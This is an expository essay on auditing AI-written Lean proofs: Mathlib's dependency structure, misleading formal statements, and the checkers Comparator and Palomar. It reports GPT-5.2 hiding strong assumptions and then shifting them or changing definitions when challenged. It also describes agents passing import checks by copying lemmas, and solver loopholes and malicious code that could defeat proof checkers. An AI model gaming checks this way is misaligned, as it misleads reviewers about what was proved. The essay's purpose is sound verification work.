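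The `rev` line protects the project from changes in Mathlib until its authors upgrade. Many proofs may then fail at once. Two projects that fix different versions can't be used together until one of them changes its version. Some authors fix an exact revision rather than a release. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (2026) fixes an exact revision of Mathlib and tells readers to preserve the three files that record the versions.

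A much larger example is the 175,187-file Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that L. Alpöge released in November 2026. Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, built it from source and traced its dependencies. The two version numbers and the three axioms fit on a few lines, but the proof depends, directly or indirectly, on 1,478,219 named items, including many from Mathlib. The build took 52 hours and 12 minutes on 20 processor cores and produced 98 GB of output. After 19 hours, Schiller had to stop the build to increase the machine's memory from 31 to 62 GB.

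Such a list contains everything a proof mentions, which may be more than it needs. One item in the Riemann proof, `anyGeometry`, is a condition that holds of everything by definition. Schiller found proofs that pass along evidence for this condition, but none that extract information from it. Schiller did not test whether the whole proof would work without the condition.

### What Mathlib's network looks like

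*The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) maps the library as it stood on 2 February 2026, when it had 308,129 declarations in 7,563 files and 8,436,366 links between declarations. A link means that the compiled form of one declaration mentions another. *TheoremGraph* gives similar figures, 351,397 declarations and about 9.3 million links, for three Mathlib versions combined.

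Lean itself adds 74.2 per cent of the links in Li and colleagues' map, and these links do not appear in the source code. For example, the proof that no natural number is less than itself uses a single lemma in the source. Its compiled form also refers to `LT.lt`, which provides the symbol <, and `instLTNat`, which defines it for natural numbers. A reader therefore can't list all of a theorem's dependencies from the source alone.

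These hidden links also distort rankings of importance. The declaration with the most incoming links, 89,936, is `OfNat.ofNat`, which Lean uses whenever someone writes a numeral such as 2. The Chinese remainder theorem isn't in the top 100. A high count indicates how widely a change could spread, but it is a poor measure of mathematical importance.

It matters to an auditor whether a link comes from a statement or a proof. Li and colleagues found that 43.9 per cent of links occur only in the part of a declaration after its statement, which is the proof of a theorem or the body of a definition. Links from a theorem's proof can't change what the theorem says, so an auditor tracing the definitions it depends on can ignore them, but needs to follow links from the body of a definition. Theorems account for 89 per cent of all links, so most of the 43.9 per cent must come from proofs.

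A file's import lines are a poor guide to what it uses. When a declaration uses something from another file, 92.2 per cent of the time its own file does not import that other file directly. The median share of an import that a file uses is 1.6 per cent, or two declarations out of 125. When someone changes a definition, the import graph lists every downstream file as one that could be affected, though most may never mention the definition. The graph of declarations gives a much shorter and more useful list.

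In Mathlib, 99.98 per cent of declarations belong to a single connected network. Lean Pool's public graph consists of separate projects. Ilin counts 1,389,967 links within these projects, of which 530,547 are in one project on the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations. The project on Gödel's theorems has 137,739, and one on language generation has 1,823. The totals for Mathlib and Lean Pool aren't comparable, because Lean Pool's graph leaves out links to Mathlib and skips over the declarations that Lean generates. It also leaves out links between projects, so it can't show how far a change in one project would affect the others.

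### How imports slow a build

Lean can compile several files at once, but it has to finish a file's imports before it starts on the file itself. Suppose file A takes 4 seconds to compile, B takes 5 and C takes 3. If C imports B and B imports A, the build takes 12 seconds, however many processors are available. If B doesn't actually use anything from A, deleting that import lets Lean compile A and B at the same time, and the build takes 8 seconds.

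The needless import also makes changes harder to assess. Someone who edits A would have to consider B and C as well, and until recently Lean would have recompiled both.

Li and colleagues found that 4,122 of 23,570 import links, or 17.5 per cent, were redundant because another import already supplied the same file. They describe this as a constraint on build speed, but a redundant import can't delay the build because the file has to wait for the same material anyway. Imports slow the build unnecessarily when they make a file wait for something it doesn't need.

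Li and colleagues also report that the slowest chain of imports in Mathlib passes through 161 files, and that building in parallel could therefore be at most 22.4 times as fast as building one file at a time. They calculate this limit as 7,563 divided by 161, but that is 47. A measured build is more informative. Ullrich (2026), in *A deep dive into Lean's processing pipeline*, reports that a large server built Mathlib's 9,000 or so files in nine and a half minutes, with the equivalent of 23 processors busy on average. The server's chip has 48 cores, so many stood idle, probably partly because a file can't be built until its imports are ready.

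On smaller machines, imports matter less. Ilin built three libraries on the same machine with 16 processors:

| Library | Lines (million) | Build time (minutes) | Processor hours | Peak memory (GiB) | Processor hours per million lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean Pool | 3.23 | 60.3 | 14.3 | 20.0 | 4.4 |
| Mathlib | 2.33 | 37.4 | 9.4 | 7.4 | 4.0 |
| Tau Ceti | 1.46 | 30.9 | 7.1 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

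Each build kept about 14 or 15 of the 16 processors busy (processor hours divided by build time), so better imports could have saved very little time on this machine.

Tau Ceti, which AI systems wrote, took about a fifth more processor time per line to build than Mathlib. This modest difference comes from one build of each library on a machine that was also running other tasks. Lean Pool needed nearly three times as much memory as Mathlib, a larger gap that could matter to someone checking the archive on a laptop. Tau Ceti has since grown to more than four times the size in the table.

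### Controls on imports

Baanen and colleagues describe several tools for keeping Mathlib's imports in order. Mario Carneiro's `shake` looks for imports that a file doesn't use. The `directoryDependency` linter warns about unintended links between different areas, such as a basic file about orderings importing measure theory. It can't forbid all links between areas, because mathematics is full of them. After removing redundant imports, Li and colleagues found that 37.1 per cent of the rest connect different top-level folders.

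The automatic comment on each pull request also reports changes in transitive imports, the files that a file imports directly or indirectly. Reviewers can therefore see when a one-line change to a basic file would add hundreds of imports to every file that depends on it.

These checks need upkeep too. When Mathlib changed its import syntax in November 2025, one contributor noticed that the comment on a pull request failed to show an increase in imports. The script was probably looking for lines that began with `import`, while the new lines began with `public import`. `shake` stopped working at the same time, and Morrison (2025), in *Mathlib has moved to the new module system*, said the automatic checks would run without it until a "more powerful and sound" replacement was ready. By February 2026, Mathlib was again using `shake` to remove unneeded imports.

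Machines can enforce all these rules at any scale, so the rules are well suited to AI-written libraries. Lean Pool, for example, rejects any file that imports all of Mathlib. But an AI agent can satisfy an import check by copying a lemma into its own file instead of importing it, which makes the import graph look cleaner but adds a duplicate to the library.

### Hiding proofs from other files

Lean's module system limits what one file can see of another. Lean's language reference distinguishes a public scope, which importing files can see, from a private scope, which they can't by default. A file opts in with the word `module` on its first line. The first file of the example would become:

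```lean
module

public import Mathlib.Algebra.Group.Even

@[expose] public def HasEvenTerm (f : ℕ → ℕ) : Prop :=
  ∃ n, Even (f n)

public theorem hasEvenTerm_or_not (f : ℕ → ℕ) :
    HasEvenTerm f ∨ ¬ HasEvenTerm f :=
  Classical.em _
```

Declarations are private unless the author marks them `public`, and proofs are always private. The content of a public definition is also hidden unless the author adds `@[expose]`. A file without the `module` line can still use that content. But if the second file of the example became a module too, it would stop compiling without `@[expose]`, because its proof relies on the fact that `HasEvenTerm f` means `∃ n, Even (f n)`. The author could instead leave the content hidden and add a public lemma that states this fact.

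A file can also have private imports, which it can use in its proofs but not in its public statements. Since many of Mathlib's dependencies occur only in proofs, private imports could eventually replace many public ones.

If someone changes only a proof, Lean recompiles that file but not the files that import it, which is safe because of proof irrelevance. Morrison demonstrated this by changing a proof in the middle of Mathlib and rebuilding the library almost instantly. Adding a new public theorem still forces Lean to recompile everything downstream, because a tactic in a later file might find the theorem and behave differently.

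The main long-term benefit for library authors may be that they can change hidden details without breaking other people's work. Lean's language reference lists this among the system's purposes. For instance, Mathlib constructs the real numbers from Cauchy sequences, but later files could use only the standard facts about real numbers. Morrison expects that changing the definitions about Cauchy sequences would then require recompiling only as far as that construction.

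Mathlib adopted the module system on 19 November 2025, but the move hid few definitions. To make it manageable, contributors put a line at the top of almost every file that makes its declarations public and exposes their definitions. In February 2026, Li and colleagues counted 1,912 private imports and 45,289 public ones, so only about 4 per cent were private. (This count includes more imports than their main graph.) Ullrich reported in April that 64 per cent of Mathlib's compiled data was private, but proofs become private automatically, so this figure is weak evidence of how many definitions authors have chosen to hide.

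The move still immediately cut the memory needed to load Mathlib by 2.8 GB, or 48 per cent. It also took up contributors' time, and one of them spent two to three hours resolving conflicts in 50 open pull requests. Another predicted problem occurred on the first day, when the author of a new file forgot to make anything in it public. A new linter soon caught a second case.

For auditors, the module system narrows the set of files that a change can affect. It doesn't show whether an exposed definition is right, and a library that hides few definitions gets only part of the benefit.

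### If every layer is ten times too long

In *sloplib*, Buzzard (2026) asked other Lean users what would happen to a copy of Mathlib that AI systems extended freely and maintained themselves. Buzzard assumed that its proofs would be ten times as long as an expert's. Joseph Myers, another contributor, suspected that the problem would compound, because the AI systems might also write ten times as many lemmas and definitions as necessary and repeat larger pieces of theory in ten slightly different versions. Myers estimated that the result would be 10^n times as long for proofs of depth n.

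Suppose an expert would cover a topic with ten lemmas of ten lines each, or 100 lines. Proofs ten times as long bring this to 1,000 lines. Ten times as many lemmas, each with an equally bloated proof, make 10,000. Ten versions of the whole topic make 100,000. The outcome depends heavily on the factor at each level:

| Excess at each level | 1 level | 2 levels | 3 levels | 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
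| 10 times | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 times | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 1.2 times | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

The estimate assumes that the factor is the same at every level and that the levels are independent. In practice, the effects at different levels may offset each other, because an agent that splits a long proof into many lemmas usually makes each one shorter.

It also assumes that agents copy material rather than reuse it. If three layers of theory should each take 100 lines, and an AI system writes each layer once at ten times that length, the total is 3,000 lines instead of 300, which is still only ten times too long. The factor rises above ten only if each higher layer contains its own versions of the material below it.

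The "depth" in the formula therefore can't be the number of results that build on one another. Li and colleagues found that the longest chain of declarations in Mathlib has 84 steps, and 10^84 is more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. The estimate makes sense only for a few levels of organisation, such as proofs, lemmas and whole theories. It also leaves out any cleanup along the way.

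The evidence so far doesn't support tenfold growth at several levels. The closest comparison is an anecdote from the same discussion. Markus de Medeiros described an AI-written port of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs, from Rocq to Lean. Its code was about ten times as long as the original, while the parts people had ported were about as complex as the original. The port proceeded in stages that built on each other, so strong compounding should have produced far more than ten times the code. But de Medeiros noticed that later stages were worse than early ones, with "huge proof terms everywhere", which suggests some compounding.

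Lean Pool's clean-ups suggest much less excess. The five library-wide changes that Ilin measured removed 113,721 lines in total, equivalent to 3.5 per cent of the archive's size in September 2026, whereas 90 per cent of the code would be unnecessary if it were ten times too long. However, people wrote a third of the projects, and agents that shorten individual proofs may not notice that a whole theory is redundant.

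The low duplicate counts in AI-written libraries don't suggest tenfold repetition either, but they can miss the slightly different versions that worried Myers. A proper test would have an expert and an AI system formalize the same theory in several layers, then compare the lengths of their versions at each layer. Until someone does this, Myers's formula is best read as a warning about copying.

### One library or many projects

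Myers's warning bears on an older dispute about how to organise formal mathematics. Rute (2021) started a discussion, *Accurate description of mathlib's explosive growth*, in which contributors compared the major libraries. Carneiro argued there that central maintenance is crucial for large-scale proof development, even though it goes against usual practice in computer science. Carneiro had learned this from set.mm, the main library of the Metamath system, and applied it to the early design of Mathlib.

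At the time, set.mm was a single text file of about a million lines. Roughly the last fifth consisted of "mathboxes", where contributors had more freedom to design their own material. One mathbox was not supposed to use theorems from another. If a contributor wanted to use a theorem from someone else's mathbox, the two had to arrange to move it into the main part. The entire file, including the mathboxes, had to pass the checker at all times.

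Other contributors gave examples of what happens without such coordination. Morrison recalled several conversations in which it turned out that Rocq had two pieces of mathematics that nobody could use together. Sébastien Gouëzel described a similar problem in Isabelle's main library, where topology and algebra used different methods for describing structures, so users mostly could not combine them. Many people thought the algebra needed rewriting, but the job was so large that nobody had done it. According to Wenda Li, Isabelle also had two developments of polynomials. They were logically equivalent, but anyone who wanted to use both might first have to prove the equivalence, which could take considerable effort.

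These examples matter because much of modern mathematics combines fields. Buzzard pointed to topological rings, which have both algebraic and topological structure and appear throughout the theory of perfectoid spaces.

One argument for independent projects is that not all results need to fit together. Gouëzel noted that the Archive of Formal Proofs is mostly computer science, where authors more often build things side by side than on top of each other. Independent entries can still share material. Wenda Li gave the example of an entry on deep learning that used another entry's theory of vector spaces. Similarly, Lean Pool's proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture reuses the archive's existing work on entropy.

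Independent projects also avoid waiting for Mathlib's reviewers. Ilin argues that strict human review limits Mathlib to linear growth, and that it therefore lacks definitions that much current research needs. Separate projects also spread out the computation needed for builds. In the 2026 discussion, Anne Baanen pointed out that Mathlib already had ten dedicated build machines. Bryan Wang worried that an unchecked AI library might no longer fit on an average mathematician's computer, so outsiders couldn't inspect it. The archive for the Riemann hypothesis has come close to that limit, with 98 GB of build output.

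Li and colleagues suggest that Mathlib itself could eventually be split into packages, since most files use little of what they import. But they also found that 50.9 per cent of links between declarations cross from one namespace to another. Splitting the library would therefore be difficult, because almost any division would separate many linked declarations.

AI systems have strengthened both sides of the argument. Shreyas Srinivas warned that AI projects would produce many variants of each definition, "on an industrial scale", and that users would have to work out which to avoid. Wang replied that people would write such code anyway, and that a shared library would at least stop the projects from drifting further apart. Srinivas answered that a shared library works only if someone reviews what goes in. Ruben Van de Velde added that a single AI-written library would not necessarily contain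 just one definition of each concept, which is the main advantage of a single library.

Palomar keeps projects the most independent of one another. It registers checked versions of separate projects, and authors who update a project have to submit it again. This suits results that people only want to cite, because the checked version never changes. It works less well for results that others want to build on, since their own projects may need a newer version of Mathlib.

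AI-written material could follow the arrangement in set.mm, a middle way between an integrated library and an archive. New results could stay in separate projects, using shared definitions where these exist, and move into the common library when a second project needs them. Someone would then have to compare the competing definitions and choose one. An integrated library requires this work before it accepts anything, whereas an archive can postpone it until somebody wants to use two results together, which may never happen for many AI-written results.

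## Statements and definitions: what a person still has to read

Someone has to read competing definitions to choose between them. Anyone who wants to rely on an AI-written theorem also has to read definitions, but can skip most of the code. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog, lists four questions to ask about a Lean project. Software can largely answer three of them: whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. The remaining question is whether the Lean statement matches the informal one.

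An auditor who trusts the kernel can skip proofs, since they can't change what a theorem says, and can also skip definitions used only inside proofs. Suppose a proof about Mathlib's `Even` uses the faulty `IsEven` from the first section, under which every number is even. To finish, the proof has to derive `Even` from `IsEven`. The kernel will reject any general rule for doing this, because 7 satisfies `IsEven` but not `Even`. A bad definition inside a proof can therefore waste the author's time, but it can't make the final theorem false.

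If the final statement itself uses `IsEven`, the proof never has to connect that definition to the ordinary meaning of "even". Any definition the statement depends on, directly or through other definitions, can change what the theorem means, and the kernel takes all of them as given. The auditor therefore has to read all of these definitions, or at least those that no trusted person has checked. Someone who wants to reuse an intermediate lemma from the same project also has to read the definitions that lemma's statement depends on.

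### One definition in 25,000 lines

In September 2025, the company Math Inc. announced that its AI system Gauss had formalized the strong prime number theorem in about 25,000 lines of Lean. The theorem describes how many primes there are up to a large number x and limits how far the true count can stray from the estimate. Mathematicians often state it with a function ψ(x), which adds log p for every power of a prime p up to x. Up to 10, the prime powers are 2, 4, 8, 3, 9, 5 and 7, so ψ(10) = 3 log 2 + 2 log 3 + log 5 + log 7 = log 2520, or about 7.83. The theorem says that ψ(x) is close to x, with an error that shrinks relative to x at a definite rate. In Lean, one could write it like this:

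```lean
noncomputable def psi (x : ℝ) : ℝ := ∑ n ∈ Finset.Icc 1 ⌊x⌋₊, Λ n

theorem strong_pnt : ∃ c > 0,
    (fun x => psi x - x) =O[atTop] fun x => x * exp (-c * √(log x))
```

Here `⌊x⌋₊` rounds x down to a natural number, and `Λ` is Mathlib's name for the function that is log p at powers of a prime p and 0 elsewhere. `=O[atTop]` means "at most a constant times, for all large x". The only new definition is `psi`.

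Rute (2025) noted in *Checking large AI generated projects* that Gauss's statement used only one definition from outside Mathlib, and that this definition depended only on definitions in Mathlib. An auditor who trusts Mathlib therefore needs to read only one definition and one theorem statement out of 25,000 lines.

In the version above, the auditor should check that the sum includes x itself when x is a whole number, and that `c` is introduced before `x`, so that the same constant works for every x. Mathlib defines the square root of a negative number as 0, which affects the formula when x is below 1, but this is harmless here because the theorem concerns only large x.

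As Rute pointed out, the theorem is about a hundred years old, so nobody would doubt it even if Gauss's proof turned out to be wrong. An audit matters more when the Lean proof is the main reason to believe the result.

### Five lines that rest on 5,600

The classification of finite simple groups is the theorem that every finite simple group either belongs to one of several known families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a formal proof in autumn 2026. Its final statement takes up five lines of a file in Tau Ceti, but those lines refer to all the families and sporadic groups, and Mathlib lacks most of the sporadic ones. According to Xena, the file imports over 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning.

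An auditor can therefore skip about 98 per cent of the imported lines. But reading the rest would take 93 hours at one minute a line, and the auditor would need to know the sporadic groups well to notice a mistake. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

Buzzard considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. Suppose a slip in the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, had produced some other group. The real Monster would then be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no proof could exist. This argument rules out missing groups but not extra ones. A careless definition that let in extra groups would only make it easier to prove that every finite simple group is on the list.

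An unproved conjecture lacks even this support. A proposed addition to Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of open problems in Lean, states the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in algebraic geometry. The statement relies on more than 10,000 lines of Lean outside Mathlib, partly because Mathlib has no cycle class map, a basic notion in the conjecture. If an AI system proved this statement, people would still have to check whether it correctly expresses the Hodge conjecture.

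### How a proved statement can miss its target

In February 2026, Tao warned that subtle errors in a formal statement can let a claim be proved "on a technicality", particularly if AI also wrote the statement.

The first section showed a theorem with two contradictory hypotheses side by side. Lean also lets users declare variables and assumptions once for many theorems, so contradictory hypotheses can appear earlier in the file, where they are harder to notice. *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025) mentions inconsistent variables before a theorem as a simple way to make a false proof look believable.

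```lean
variable {K : Type*} [Field K] [CharZero K] [Finite K]

theorem exists_root (p : Polynomial K) : ∃ x, p.eval x = 0
```

The theorem appears to state that every polynomial over a field K has a root. This is false for every field, since the constant polynomial 1 has no root. But the first line, which could be 300 lines further up, requires K to be finite and to have characteristic zero. Every field of characteristic zero is infinite, so no such K exists and Lean will accept a proof.

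**Values where ordinary mathematics has none.** A function in Lean has to return something for every input. Mathlib therefore sets the result of dividing by zero to 0, and does the same for infinite sums that don't converge. Both of these theorems have proofs:

```lean
theorem exists_one_div_eq_zero : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0
theorem harmonic_sum : ∑' n : ℕ, 1 / (n : ℝ) = 0
```

The first is true because x can be 0. The second is about the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. These conventions make Mathlib easier to use, because authors don't have to prove that a denominator is nonzero every time they write a fraction. But they also mean that a missing condition causes no error.

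**Truncated subtraction.** Natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean gives 3 − 5 the value 0 when both are natural numbers.

```lean
theorem sq_sub_nonneg (m n : ℕ) : 0 ≤ m ^ 2 + n ^ 2 - 2 * m * n
```

The theorem m² + n² − 2mn ≥ 0, stated for natural numbers, is true because the left side is a natural number and so is at least 0. It would remain true with 100 in place of 2, so it is not a formal version of the fact it resembles, that (m − n)² is never negative. Over the integers, the version with 100 is false, since m = n = 1 gives −98.

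**A formal statement can be wrong because it has a missing or extra condition.** Buzzard gives the example of stating Fermat's Last Theorem as aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false unless it also requires a, b and c to be positive. An author who tries to prove it will soon discover the error. But an AI system told to prove or refute it could refute it in one line, and someone might then carelessly announce that Fermat's Last Theorem is false.

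An extra condition can be deliberate. Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026) recounts how the company Logical Intelligence formalized the counterexample to Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May 2026, within a week of its announcement. The company proved in Lean that a deep result in number theory implied the counterexample, but it had not formalized the proof of that result, which takes over 100 pages. The theorem was true and useful, but a reader could see what was missing only from its statement, because `#print axioms` doesn't list hypotheses.

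**An over-special definition.** In the discussion that Buzzard started about an AI-maintained copy of Mathlib, Shreyas Srinivas reported that several large autoformalizations in theoretical computer science did not exactly prove what they claimed on paper, because they used "super-specialized definitions". A toy version might look like this:

```lean
structure Network where
  size : ℕ
  next : Fin size → Fin size
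```

The definition gives every node exactly one outgoing link. Following the links long enough must lead back to a node already visited, so a theorem that every nonempty network contains a cycle is true under this definition. It is false for networks in general, because some nodes may have no outgoing links.

Srinivas also reported that GPT-5.2 added very strong assumptions to internal lemmas while formalizing a well-known impossibility theorem about distributed computing. When Srinivas objected, the model moved the assumptions to higher-level lemmas or changed the definitions. An extra assumption in an internal lemma can't mislead a reader of the final theorem, because any proof that uses the lemma has to prove the assumption. But the reader can be misled if the assumption reaches the final statement, or if the model changes a definition that the statement uses. GPT-5.2 never proved the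 main theorem, and newer models are much stronger.

**Changed notation.** An author can also redefine the symbols. After the first line below, `+` means multiplication of natural numbers for the rest of the file:

```lean
local infixl:65 (priority := high) " + " => Nat.mul

theorem two_add_three : 2 + 3 = 6 := rfl
```

The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a page of guidelines for people who announce Lean proofs, warns that an author could use such changes to prove something that merely looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It also describes a simpler confusion between stating a claim and proving it. A Lean file that defines and names the statement 2 + 2 = 5 will compile, because defining a statement doesn't require proving it.

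An author is unlikely to redefine `+` by accident but can easily make the other errors in good faith, and a comment or a familiar name can hide any of them.

### How often statements and claims differ

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, or 13 per cent, the Lean files don't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls this corollary impressive in itself.

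The 13 per cent measures how often a reader would be wrong to assume that "comes with Lean code" means "proved in Lean". It is not a rate of failed translations, because OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems. Buzzard had no reason to expect errors in the remaining statements, but nobody had yet checked them systematically.

The figure for unreviewed drafts appears to be higher. Experts revised 31 per cent of the formal statements for the FormalTCS benchmark, though some of those revisions may have been minor.

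Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a small self-audit of an AI-written website, in which AI agents compared the site's claims with the 26 Lean files behind them. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, and most of the claims matched, but 13 statements went beyond what the files proved and were corrected. The audit also listed 20 other possible problems. Most of these were a further kind of mismatch, in which a file proved an exact result about its own definition but the web page applied that result to the real thing the definition stood for.

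These figures suggest that an auditor who reads only main statements will find problems often enough to justify the time, though none of them is an error rate for finished AI-written libraries.

### Rute's procedure

After the Gauss announcement, Rute asked other Lean users how anyone should verify a large AI-written proof. A common answer was to check that it compiles, that it uses only the three standard axioms, and that it passes lean4checker, a program that sends the compiled proofs through the kernel again. Rute objected that none of this shows whether the statement is correct. By the end of the discussion, Rute had proposed five steps:

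1. Trace the main theorem and all the definitions it uses.
2. Put only these into a template project, with `sorry` in place of every proof.
3. Read the template.
4. Run lean4checker on the full project.
5. Use SafeVerify, or a similar program, to compare the template with the full project.

For the prime number theorem above, the template would contain `psi` and `strong_pnt`. SafeVerify then checks that the full project proves the same statement, with the same definitions and no forbidden axioms. At the time, it did not check the files that the final one imported, so it could have missed a false proof in one of them. Lean4checker covers those files but doesn't compare statements or check axioms, which is why Rute wanted both programs.

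Only the third step requires someone who understands the mathematics. It is unclear where the first step should stop, since every definition depends on others, down to the foundations of Lean. Rute was unsure whether to trust all of Mathlib's definitions, and suggested stopping at common ones that many theorems use. An error in `Even` would have broken hundreds of proofs by now, but an error in an obscure definition that only two lemmas mention could go unnoticed, even in Mathlib.

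### Comparator

The Lean FRO developed *Comparator* to check proofs in AI competitions. It combines the mechanical steps of Rute's procedure in one program. The auditor supplies a short reference file, called the challenge, and the prover supplies a solution:

```lean
-- Challenge.lean
import Mathlib
theorem sum_even (m n : ℕ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
    Even (m + n) := sorry

-- Solution.lean
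import Project.Parity
theorem sum_even (m n : ℕ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
    Even (m + n) := even_add_even m n hm hn
```

`Project.Parity` could be two lines long or two million. A settings file lists the theorems to compare and the axioms to allow. The program then works as follows:

1. It builds each file in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what hostile code can do, and exports the compiled results.
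2. It checks that the theorem has the same statement in both files, and that every declaration the statement uses is identical.
3. It checks that the solution uses only the permitted axioms.
4. It sends the solution through Lean's kernel, and through a second, independent kernel if the user wishes.

Comparator compares compiled declarations, not source text, so it catches most of the tricks described above if they occur only in the solution. A redefined `+`, a hidden requirement that K is finite, or a private version of `Even` would each make the solution's statement differ from the challenge's. But Comparator would not catch the same error in the challenge itself. If the challenge contained `harmonic_sum`, Comparator would accept a valid proof of it.

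Comparator's guarantee therefore assumes that the auditor controls or trusts the challenge and everything it imports. It also assumes that the auditor has not already compiled the solution, because malicious code in it could have altered the challenge. If an AI system wrote both files, the auditor still has to check the challenge, which is shorter than the solution.

Some challenges leave a definition for the solver to fill in, which creates another loophole. In an example from Comparator's documentation, the solver has to settle the Riemann hypothesis by defining a proposition, `ChallengeSolution`, and proving that it is equivalent to the hypothesis. The challenge's author expects the solver to choose `True` or `False`, but a solver could define `ChallengeSolution` as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which would make the equivalence trivial. According to the documentation, solutions that fill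 in a definition must always go to an additional verifier, who may have to be human.

For well-known problems, the community can prepare trustworthy challenges in advance. Mathlib contains statements of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis, and its maintainers have checked both. In December 2025, Rute called for similar files for many open problems that import nothing from outside Mathlib. Joseph Myers replied that Mathlib would first need more definitions, since Formal Conjectures had over 4,000 lines of its own supporting material.

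Timothy Chow, another participant, thought an ordinary theorem in a preprint was a harder case than a famous conjecture. The average referee would struggle to confirm that the Lean theorem matches the one in the paper, even if the author cooperates. No one will have prepared a challenge for such a theorem, so the author or the author's AI system has to write one.

### Palomar

In *Palomar*, Tao (2026) announced on 18 August that a new registry of Lean-verified mathematics, also called Palomar, was open for submissions. The Lean FRO and the institute ICARM incubated it, and Tao is on its scientific advisory board. He compares it, as a first approximation, to a preprint server for Lean proofs. The registry accepts old and new results, whether people or AI systems wrote them.

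Each entry refers to a fixed version of a public repository, which has to contain three things:

- a challenge file with a short, readable Lean version of the claims;
- a solution of any length;
- a file called `formalization.yaml`, which describes the results in ordinary language and gives other information about the project.

The last of these also records who wrote the project, how much they used automation, and how the result relates to its sources. An author must state whether the project formalizes a published proof, adapts one, proves a known result independently or presents a new result. Palomar's *Registry of Lean-verified mathematics* publishes the exact statement, the libraries it uses and the review comments.

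Palomar first uses Comparator to check that the solution proves exactly what the challenge states. A large language model then checks whether the informal description appears to match the challenge and whether the repository meets some minimum standards. Tao describes this second check as non-deterministic, so the same submission could get different verdicts on different runs.

The language model compares two texts that usually come from the same author. It may catch a description that mentions uniform convergence when the theorem establishes something weaker. But if the Lean code for the paper on Lech's conjecture were submitted with an accurate description of Corollary 5.4, the entry should pass both checks, and a reader who knew only the paper's title could still believe that Lean had verified the conjecture.

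Tao stresses that Palomar is not a peer-reviewed journal, and that its checks fall well short of a proper human review for novelty, interest and accuracy. The registry's template for new submissions includes a similar warning that a successful run of Comparator, the mechanical part of the checks, doesn't establish mathematical significance, novelty or faithfulness to a source.

The template also has rules to keep the challenge readable. Every definition the statement needs must have a precise mathematical meaning and a comment. The challenge may import only Lean's core, Mathlib, Tau Ceti and the computer science library CSLib, although the proof can use any library. Palomar prominently flags imports from Tau Ceti and CSLib because they add to what a reader has to trust. Without that flag, the five-line classification theorem would look as easy to audit as a theorem about even numbers. According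 to TauCetiProject, AI reviewers look for misformalized statements in Tau Ceti, but that doesn't mean a person has read the definitions.

A submission from September 2026 shows how people can add what the registry leaves out. *How I Vibed a Proof of Conway's Conjecture* (Abramov, 2026) describes using AI models for a month to prove a 50-year-old conjecture about the omnific integers, which play the role of whole numbers in John Conway's surreal numbers. Abramov, a self-described "math noob", did not rely on understanding the proof. It passed Palomar's mechanical checks, and a few people who knew both Lean and the field separately read the statement and said it seemed correct. No mathematician had independently verified the proof. If the kernel is sound, the remaining doubt is mainly about the statement, which is only twelve lines long but relies on the definition of an entire number system.

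### Testing a definition

An author can also check a definition by proving theorems about it that would be false if it were wrong, much as programmers write small tests for their code. Rute suggested following the example of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to formalize a theorem by Peter Scholze about liquid vector spaces. The Lean community's *Introducing Mathlib Changelog* records that the project finished on 14 July 2022. Few readers could have judged its definitions from the code alone, so the project supplied test theorems for them. Ideally, Rute says, only the intended definition should satisfy such theorems.

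For evenness, two theorems are enough:

```lean
theorem isEven_zero : IsEven 0
theorem isEven_succ (n : ℕ) : IsEven (n + 1) ↔ ¬ IsEven n
```

The first test settles the case of 0. The second then settles 1, 2, 3 and so on, so any definition that passes both must agree with ordinary evenness. The faulty `IsEven` passes the first test and fails the second, because it is true of both 0 and 1.

A useful set of tests for a definition has to include cases that the definition should exclude, as well as cases it should cover. Under the faulty definition, an author could still prove that 0 is even, that 2n is always even and that the sum of two even numbers is even. The conclusion of each is that something is even, so a definition under which everything is even passes all three.

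A good test for `psi` is that ψ(n) equals the logarithm of the least common multiple of 1, 2, …, n, which is log 2520 for n = 10. An auditor who has never seen the function Λ can understand this test. For a sporadic group, one could prove that the group in the Lean file is simple and has the right number of elements. Group theorists already know from the classification of finite simple groups that this would be enough to identify the group.

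Such a proof might be extremely long, but the auditor would not have to read it. Rute points out that AI can supply the proofs of the tests. This suits AI-written libraries well, because machines can quickly write proofs that spare people the slow work of reading definitions. A person still has to read the test statements and decide whether they determine what the definition means. If those statements use further unfamiliar definitions, the auditor has gained little.

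Myers distinguishes between having enough lemmas to be confident that a definition means what its author intended and having enough to use it conveniently in serious proofs. An auditor needs only the first set of lemmas. An AI system that has to prove one theorem may produce neither set, because it can stop once it has the lemmas for that theorem.

### How long does checking take?

In February 2026, Buzzard and Chris Henson disagreed about how much work it would take to review AI-written definitions. Henson argued that people could leave AI-written proofs to the kernel, but that deciding whether a definition matches the informal mathematics was an inherently human judgement. Henson thought reviewing AI-written definitions required more diligence than reviewing proofs, so it was an open question whether using AI would save any work overall. Buzzard agreed that people had to verify important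 definitions, but did not think this would take much time.

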